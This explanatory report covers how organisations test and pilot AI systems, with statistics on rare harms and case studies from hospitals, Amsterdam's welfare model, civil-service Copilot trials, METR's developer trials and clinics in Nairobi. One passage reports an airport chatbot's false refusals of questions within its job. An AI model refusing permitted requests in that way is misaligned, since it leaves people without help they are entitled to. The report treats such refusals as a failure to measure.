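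Many organisations lack the skills to build such tests. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that had language-model products with 16 specialist testing firms. Nearly all the products were already in use, though some only with selected users. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

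Changi General Hospital's product summarises medical reports and recommends when each patient should return for follow-up. The obvious test is to compare its final recommendation with a doctor's. The testing firm, Softserve, added two checks inside the product. It compared the facts the model extracted from the reports with a correct list. It then used ordinary code to run the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree and see which recommendation they implied.

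These checks help to locate an error. If the model recommends the wrong interval, checking the number of polyps it extracted shows whether it misread the reports or went wrong in a later step. The checks also don't need another language model to grade the answer. But they suit only tasks with a fixed guideline, and somebody still had to annotate the hospital's historical records before Softserve could use the records. Of the 17 participants, 13 named finding or creating suitable test data as a challenge.

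The testers of Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers worried about bad answers, but they also measured false refusals. These are cases where the chatbot declined a question that was within its job and that its documents could answer. A team that looks only for harmful replies will miss false refusals, and can cause more of them by tightening the filters.

The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot can help readers choose tests but cannot show how many of the 17 products worked well. Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, has run continuously since July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, and products qualify only if testing them would teach the organisers something new. Taking part does not bring regulatory approval.

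### Silent mode

In silent mode, the chatbot drafts an answer to each new message while the nurses reply as usual, without seeing the drafts. The hospital later compares the drafts with the nurses' replies. Patients receive only the nurses' replies, so a bad draft harms nobody.

Silent mode shows whether the system works with data as it arrives. A past record may look complete because a clerk filled the gaps a week later, but the operation notes may still be missing when a patient writes. Silent mode also shows how many cases the system would pass to staff each day. If the chatbot would refer 80 messages a night to a nurse who can handle 30, the hospital can learn this without overwhelming anyone.

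The nurses haven't seen the drafts yet, so their decisions are a fairer comparison now than they will be later. But nurses can also be wrong. When a draft differs from a nurse's decision, someone has to find out which was right, perhaps by phoning the patient or waiting for the wound to heal.

Silent mode works less well for conversations than for single decisions. A system that reads X-rays can fully process every image. But a patient's second message responds to what the nurse wrote, so the hospital can judge little beyond the chatbot's first reply. If the chatbot would have asked about fever and the nurse did not, the hospital can't know how the patient would have answered.

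### Limited live use with a fallback

In the third stage, people act on the output. The hospital might offer the chatbot to hernia patients on one ward, on weekdays, with the old telephone line fully staffed and a nurse able to switch the chatbot off. Managers should decide in advance what would make them stop the pilot, such as the chatbot telling even one patient with a serious infection to wait.

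The pilot is the hospital's first chance to see how people change their behaviour. Nurses who read the first drafts carefully may start to skim later ones. Patients may learn that mentioning chest pain brings a nurse quickly, and start mentioning it when they have none. Work may also shift to people outside the pilot, such as the family doctors whom the chatbot tells patients to ring.

A good fallback, such as having nurses check a chatbot's drafts, protects patients but also makes the chatbot look safer than it is. If nurses catch 12 dangerous drafts in a month before any patient is harmed, the outcome figures look excellent. The hospital should count each dangerous draft the nurses catch as a failure of the chatbot. Otherwise it may expand the service to five wards with the same number of nurses, who will then catch fewer of the mistakes. Pilots also tend to get the keenest staff and close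 attention from the supplier, neither of which will extend to the whole hospital.

### What a clean record can show

If the chatbot handles 1,000 conversations and none leads to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence range. The formula used earlier for small samples of nurses gives the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases as (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the true rate of serious harm. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this result the rule of three.

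The rule gives only the highest rate that fits reasonably well with the clean record, and the true rate may be far lower. But if the hospital handles 40,000 conversations a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 120 cases of serious harm annually. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 conversations without serious harm, more than most pilots include, which is one reason to keep counting after the pilot ends.

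The cases must also be independent. If the 1,000 conversations came from 200 patients, and each patient kept asking about the same wound, the hospital has closer to 200 cases, and the limit rises to 1.5%. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. If a patient goes to a different hospital with sepsis, the first hospital's records won't show it.

Specialists make mistakes with this arithmetic too. A co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the firms that tested the airport chatbot, writes in a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report that about 10,000 prompts are needed to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. Testing 10,000 independent prompts would reveal such a failure only about 63% of the time, and reaching 99.99% would take roughly 92,000.

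### Criteria fixed beforehand

By the end of a pilot, managers have spent money, staff have got used to the system and someone's reputation may depend on its success. They also have dozens of measures to choose from. If a system has no effect on any of 20 independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look better.

Before the live stage, the hospital can protect itself by writing down a few measures, the result it needs on each, and who will decide. It might require that nurses see 95% of urgent messages within ten minutes and that calls to the ward fall by a tenth. It should also say what will happen if the result is unclear. If the pilot is too small to settle the matter, the hospital should extend it or stop. Without such a rule, a pilot often turns into permanent use by default.

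### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through most of these stages with unusual openness. Caseworkers there decide which welfare applications need investigation. Investigators can then ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated.

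Amsterdam first tried its welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
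| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Whether the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. They were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise each group's share of needless investigations, because it considered them a burden that should be shared equally. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model that is equal on one of these measures will usually be unequal on another.

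The city then adjusted the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among those that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between facts associated with non-Western nationality and a need for investigation. On the older applications, people with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged, and after the reweighting the two groups were nearly equal. But the city did not try to correct other differences, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

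In mid-2023 the city used the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and the share of flags that proved justified barely changed. Bias also reappeared in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

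The model may have flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Running the model in silent mode on current applications for a few weeks and counting the flags could have exposed the problem before it affected anyone.

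The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, and the city admitted that its staff's labels involved subjective judgement. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in 13 such pilots. The real rates may have been different, but 1,600 applications are few for comparing groups.

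Accounts differ on whether the city kept a proper comparison between the model and its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare them. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, may reconcile these accounts. It describes staff who checked each flagged application before any investigation and others who could still refer an unflagged one. By that description, a person saw every application, but nobody screened all of them without knowing which ones the model had flagged.

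Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023 because he would have found it very difficult to justify such a biased algorithm. The city estimates that the project cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

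One of the model's developers objected that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose screening, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. This criticism would be fair if the city had based its decision on bias alone, since the caseworkers never had to pass the same test. But Smart Check had also failed on its other criterion. It led to more investigations without finding errors more efficiently, so it offered little benefit to justify its risks, however its mistakes were distributed.

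In 2022, before the pilot, an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop the project. The council argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Good pilot results would have weakened this argument but could not have settled it.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Organisations often judge a pilot by comparing the months before it with the months after. Suppose calls to the hospital's pilot ward fall from 300 a month to 240 after patients get the chatbot. The chatbot may have little to do with the fall, for several reasons.

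Patients or wards that volunteer may be the ones most comfortable with technology, and the chatbot could do much less for everyone else. A short pilot can also overstate the chatbot's effect if patients try it out of curiosity and then drop it, or understate it if staff are slow at first and improve later. Calls may fall because the hospital rewrote its leaflets or did fewer difficult operations during the pilot. And if managers chose the ward because its calls had just reached a peak, the number would probably have fallen without the chatbot.

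A comparison ward helps separate the chatbot's effect from other changes. If calls to a similar ward without the chatbot fell from 300 to 270 over the same months, then 30 of the 60 calls probably disappeared for reasons that affected both wards. The remaining 30 are a better estimate of the chatbot's effect, provided calls would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both wards. Assigning wards or patients at random makes that assumption much safer.

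### Copilot in the British civil service

In late 2024, several UK government departments piloted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) reports that 20,000 civil servants took part in a trial across government and estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. In the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

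The Department for Work and Pensions ran its own trial and estimated the saving at 19 minutes a day. The analysis used a form of regression that estimates several related outcomes together. This can adjust for recorded differences between people, but not for unmeasured ones such as enthusiasm. Markson (2026) notes in *Copilot trial* that the 3,549 participants were office staff and that the trial excluded frontline workers, such as those in Jobcentres.

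The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) combined users' estimates of time saved with observed tasks. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November 2024 it asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot and estimating how long it would have taken without it. Analysts later watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and a colleague marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

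The analysts corrected the diary figures by counting time as lost when someone had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. For image generation, these corrections turned a saving of 1.5 hours per task into a loss of half an hour. They may understate the value of new tasks, since a meeting summary that nobody would otherwise have written can still be useful.

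Multiplying the corrected savings by the number of tasks of each kind gives about two hours a week per diarist, or roughly 25 minutes a working day. This is close to the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial. The agreement is only weak support for either figure, because both rest on people's guesses about how long they would have taken without Copilot. The observed tasks provide a rough check on those guesses.

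| Task | Saving in diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with, out of 5 | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports or research | 48 min | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 min | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Data analysis | 36 min | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentations | None | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Copilot helped people summarise documents according to both methods. The results conflict for data analysis, where diarists reported a large saving but the observed users were slower and less accurate than their colleagues. The results for presentations conflict less than they appear to, because diarists reported saving 48 minutes per presentation before the corrections, which fits the faster observed times. The corrections removed most of that saving because people had not used the slides, and the low accuracy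 score suggests that the slides were too inaccurate to use.

Only 11 people were spread over four tasks, so one skilled analyst could have changed a row of the table. The department treats these results as supplementary. The results still show that a saving reported by users should not go into a budget until someone has examined the work those users produced.

Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary and agreed to its use. Volunteers supplied 82% of the diaries. Roughly a third of volunteers replied, compared with fewer than one in five of those chosen at random. The department found no difference in satisfaction between the two groups and decided not to weight the results. But that comparison covers only people who replied, and a randomly chosen employee who disliked Copilot had little reason to fill in a diary.

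The evaluation also shows how testing many groups in a pilot can produce findings by chance. The department reported that neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied than others. It had run 14 tests on seven overlapping groups with health conditions or disabilities, and three tests passed a lenient threshold that would be met by chance one time in ten if there were no real difference. Interviews support the finding, and one user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said Copilot had "levelled the playing field". The finding deserves a proper test in the next pilot, with neurodiverse staff named in advance as a group to compare.

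72% of diarists were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of the data collection, so the department may have missed a real gain. Some interviewees had used the time for training or a lunchtime walk, which would benefit them but be hard to detect in measures of output.

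### The claim that 95% of corporate pilots fail

In August 2025, news reports spread the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

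The sample of companies and pilots was not random. People who attend such conferences may be unusually interested in AI, and companies choose which projects to announce. If the 5% success rate was calculated from the 52 organisations, it represents two or three of them.

A bigger problem is that the 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot. The report found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. Among those that ran a pilot, the failure rate on the report's figures was therefore 75%. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, a failure rate of 20%.

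Success meant that users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. This standard is demanding but loosely measured, since it relies on interviews rather than audited accounts. A pilot that was still running, or whose managers had never measured profit, would count as a failure, just like one that had harmed customers. The Department for Business and Trade's Copilot pilot would probably have counted as a failure too, although most participants who kept diaries were satisfied and nobody had made much effort to measure productivity.

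The researchers also collected their evidence in the first half of 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now. The report supports the narrower claim that few of the organisations it studied could point to a clear financial return from specialised AI tools at that time, but it is a poor guide to the chance that a new pilot will succeed. A low success rate is not necessarily a bad sign either, since a pilot that stops a bad system early, as Amsterdam's did, has served its purpose.

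## Randomised trials in working settings

A comparison ward makes a pilot more convincing, but the two wards may have differed from the start. Managers chose the hospital's pilot ward, perhaps because its nurses were keen to try something new, and keen nurses might have found other ways to cut calls. A randomised trial uses a coin toss or a computer to assign the system at random, so enthusiasm can't influence who gets it.

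Random assignment leaves chance as the only source of differences between the groups at the start, including differences nobody thought to measure, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce. This helps only when there are enough units to assign. If a hospital testing a chatbot tosses a coin to decide which of two wards gets it, the keener ward will still get it half the time. If the hospital instead tosses a coin for each of 1,000 patients, the young, the anxious and the seriously ill will divide roughly evenly between the groups. Because these patients have real wounds, unlike people in experiments with invented scenarios, the hospital can also measure whether they recover.

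### Tasks, people or whole sites

The hospital could randomise by task, for example by showing the nurse the chatbot's draft for a random half of patients' messages. Every nurse would work both ways, so differences between nurses would largely cancel out and the trial would need few nurses. However, the chatbot could also influence the replies written without its drafts. A nurse who has read 50 drafts about infected wounds may use the same reasoning when writing without one. The nurse could also paste a difficult message into a chatbot on a personal phone.

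If the hospital randomises nurses instead, half of them get drafts for every message and the rest get none. But nurses on the same shift talk to each other, and one with access might look something up for a colleague without it. If the chatbot prevents ten errors per 100 replies, and half of that benefit reaches the other nurses through such favours, the trial will show a difference of only five. Sharing usually shrinks the measured effect, but the chatbot can also inflate it by referring difficult patients to nurses without access, which makes those nurses' results worse.

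Assigning whole wards prevents most sharing, though staff who move between wards can still take habits with them. It also makes the trial's estimates less precise. Patients on one ward have the same nurses and routines, so their results tend to be alike, and each extra patient adds less information than one from a new ward. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike results within a ward are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different wards) to 1 (identical). With 20 wards of 50 patients and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 assigned individually.

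### Offered against used

Some people who are offered a system won't use it. Suppose a hospital randomly offers its chatbot to 500 of 1,000 patients, and 300 of them use it. Of those 300, 4% return to hospital, compared with 12% of the 200 who ignored the offer and 9% of the 500 who never got one. Comparing 4% with 9% could exaggerate the chatbot's effect, because the patients who used it may have been younger and healthier to begin with. Random assignment balanced the groups who did and did not receive the offer, and leaving out the non-users removes that balance.

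A fair comparison counts all patients in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the chatbot. Researchers call this intention to treat. Of the 500 patients offered the chatbot, 36 (7.2%) were readmitted, so the offer reduced readmissions by 1.8 percentage points. A manager deciding whether to provide the chatbot needs this figure, because some future patients will also ignore the offer.

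A patient deciding whether to use the chatbot needs to know its effect on those who use it. The hospital can estimate this by dividing 1.8 by the 60% of patients who used the chatbot, which gives 3 points, compared with 5 from the naive comparison. The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it and that nobody in the other group had access to the chatbot.

### METR's early-2025 trial

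The best-known trial of AI at work is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned tasks. METR recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

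Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. Fixing the tasks in advance let the researchers measure time on a known piece of work. Earlier trials had counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise simply because AI writes longer code or people split the same work into smaller pieces.

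The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 of them with AI allowed. On those, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, but could skip AI when they thought it wouldn't help. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

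Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, jobs took about 19% longer with AI. Outside economists had predicted a 39% saving and outside machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers were reasonably good at judging which jobs would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

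To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

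- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew their own code very well.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to test them separately. Some developers also found that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

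Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to beginners, new projects or later models. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant similarly accepted that a slowdown was plausible for certain tasks with early-2025 models. After seeing the results, the participant was also less confident in their feeling of being faster with newer models.

### Developers who would not work without AI

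METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when coding agents were becoming common. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the earlier trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include increases in time, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

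METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that its figures understate the speedup. More developers now refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, so the trial was likely to be missing those who expected most from it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some too.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they were withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI would cut six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 40. AI would cut the total time for all ten by 27%. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will show a saving of 5%.

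That 5% would still be a fair estimate for the six tasks in the trial, because the developer chose them before the coin toss. But it would have less external validity. Dropping a task after the toss also harms internal validity, because the two groups of tasks are then no longer alike. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, working without AI looks quicker than it is.

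Agents also made it hard to measure how long each task took, because a developer could set an agent to work, turn to an unrelated task while waiting, and perhaps start a second agent on that. METR considers time records from such work unreliable.

METR's possible remedies include shorter trials with better pay and a return to fixed tasks that researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop people from picking tasks to suit the trial, but keen AI users would have even more reason to refuse to take part, and METR would need more developers to measure the effect with the same precision.

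### Self-reports after the trials

METR has since turned to a survey, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but reported a gain in the value of their work of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gap makes sense because someone can use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, even if nobody needs it much.

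The respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. METR has reasons to doubt the survey, although both results could be right because they come from different people and measure different things. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part.

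Self-reports can mislead elsewhere too. British civil servants reported in diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but observed users were slower. The first METR trial is stronger evidence because it compared believed and measured time savings for the same people and tasks. An employer still can't correct a new survey by subtracting the trial's error of 39 percentage points, because that error came from 16 people using early-2025 tools and nobody has measured it for current ones.

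### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most consultations there are with clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. They treat patients of all ages for almost any condition. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o at several points in a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision.

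*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, which avoided comparing clinics that serve different neighbourhoods. The final groups had 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. The researchers left out 1,166 visits in which a patient saw clinicians from both groups, usually at a change of shift. They could not stop colleagues from learning from one another, and one clinician thought the tool had improved the clinic's notes, with "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

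Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 50%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

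Two doctors reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. This adds noise but should affect both groups alike. More seriously, the doctors could judge only what the clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda.

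### Getting clinicians to use the tool

Clinicians had to click a button to run an earlier version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but clinicians still often ignored it. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. It could do this for both groups because the tool ran in silent mode for clinicians without access. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the warnings were making almost no difference.

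Penda shadowed clinicians and found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once. Engineers rewrote the code so that advice arrived in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. From March, experienced users at each clinic encouraged their colleagues, and managers showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved warnings compared with others'. The rate of unresolved warnings then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

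The reduction in treatment errors was 4% during the first month and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit much of the increase to the campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. That is plausible, but Penda assigned only the tool at random, and the software improved and clinicians gained experience over the same weeks. The intervals around the two figures also overlap. The 13% is best read as the combined effect of the tool and the campaign, so a clinic that only installs the software should expect a smaller reduction.

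In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had AI Consult. The tool had produced several red warnings that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Warnings were not yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### From fewer errors to patients' health

In follow-up calls for Korom's study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) focused mainly on patients' health in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came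 back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse a difference like this when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. Michigan Public's news story *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but does not mention that the AI group had slightly more failures.

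The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller one. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told reporters that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. Most patients at a primary-care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so there are few failures for any tool to prevent. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients.

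As in Korom's study, expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had AI. Better notes are a reasonable proxy for better care, but neither study has shown that they led to healthier patients. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower with it, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The trial also differed from Korom's study in that Penda added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Reviewers considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Sharing may also have reduced the measured effect, and a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool. The result is therefore a fair estimate of the effect of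 a clinic simply providing the tool, but it may understate what the tool could do if clinicians acted on more of its advice.

### Three trials in education

Trials of AI in teaching have found effects of very different sizes. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone either continued as usual or used Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions, in half their lessons for eight weeks. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils in Tennessee for two school years. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial sessions. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own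 classes.

All three report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in mathematics | University students |
| Teachers' part | Planned and led each AI lesson | Supervised individual practice | Designed the AI tools |
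| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | Classes without the tools |
| Test | Written to fit the curriculum | The district's standard test | Mostly supervised exams on paper |
| Average effect | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | +0.32 |

In Sierra Leone, classes with the chatbot used it for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 that Google had requested. Pupils worked in pairs between a teacher's introduction and a class discussion, and 97% of their messages were about the lesson. In Tennessee, pupils practised for about 30 extra minutes a week but rarely used the AI tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the gains were about what one would expect, based on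 earlier research, from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

These differences can't establish that AI tutoring works when teachers lead it, because none of the trials randomly varied how much teachers did. The trials also differed in their learners, their length and the teaching that control groups received. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, at least some control pupils had practice software too, which left less room for improvement. A test written to fit the lessons may also detect gains that a broader test misses.

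The difference in results is also uncertain. The interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 and the one for the universities from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effects there could be close to Tennessee's. The unit of measurement also varies, because the Tennessee researchers used the spread of scores among all pupils in the schools, not only those who were behind. To learn whether teachers matter, researchers would have to give the same tutor to similar classes and randomly choose which teachers lead the sessions.

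Students who use AI more do not necessarily learn more. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it. Students given a version that offered hints instead of answers did not do worse in the exams. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most, so a tool that raises the average can also widen the gap between pupils.

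The Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials both produced larger estimates for pupils who used the tools as intended. In Tennessee, the estimated effect of a full year's participation was 0.14. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, calls this the number he wants to "anchor on". It is useful to a school that can keep pupils in the sessions all year, but 0.06 to 0.08 better describes the effect on all pupils in the chosen grades.

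Oreopoulos and Low kept following pupils who left the programme, because pupils left the remedial sessions when their scores rose. By the last term, 40% of pupils in the study had left for this reason. Counting only those who remained would have excluded many of the pupils the programme had helped. When the researchers compared only the remaining pupils, those in the chosen grades had started with significantly lower scores than the controls.

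Google estimates that completing 12 hours raised scores in Sierra Leone by 0.38. That figure is probably too high, because it is close to the overall effect divided by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours (69%), a calculation that treats a pupil with 11 hours as having gained nothing. Google's separate estimate of 0.016 per hour implies a gain of about 0.19 for 12 hours. Missing tests add some doubt to all these figures, as the trial's AEA RCT Registry entry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test but only 1,423 with complete results.

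### Results that arrive late

The main objection to such trials is that AI changes faster than researchers can publish. The last patients joined Agweyu's trial in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By then developers had released far more capable models than GPT-4o. METR similarly measured its 19% slowdown with the tools of early 2025, so quoting it as a description of today's coding agents is a misuse.

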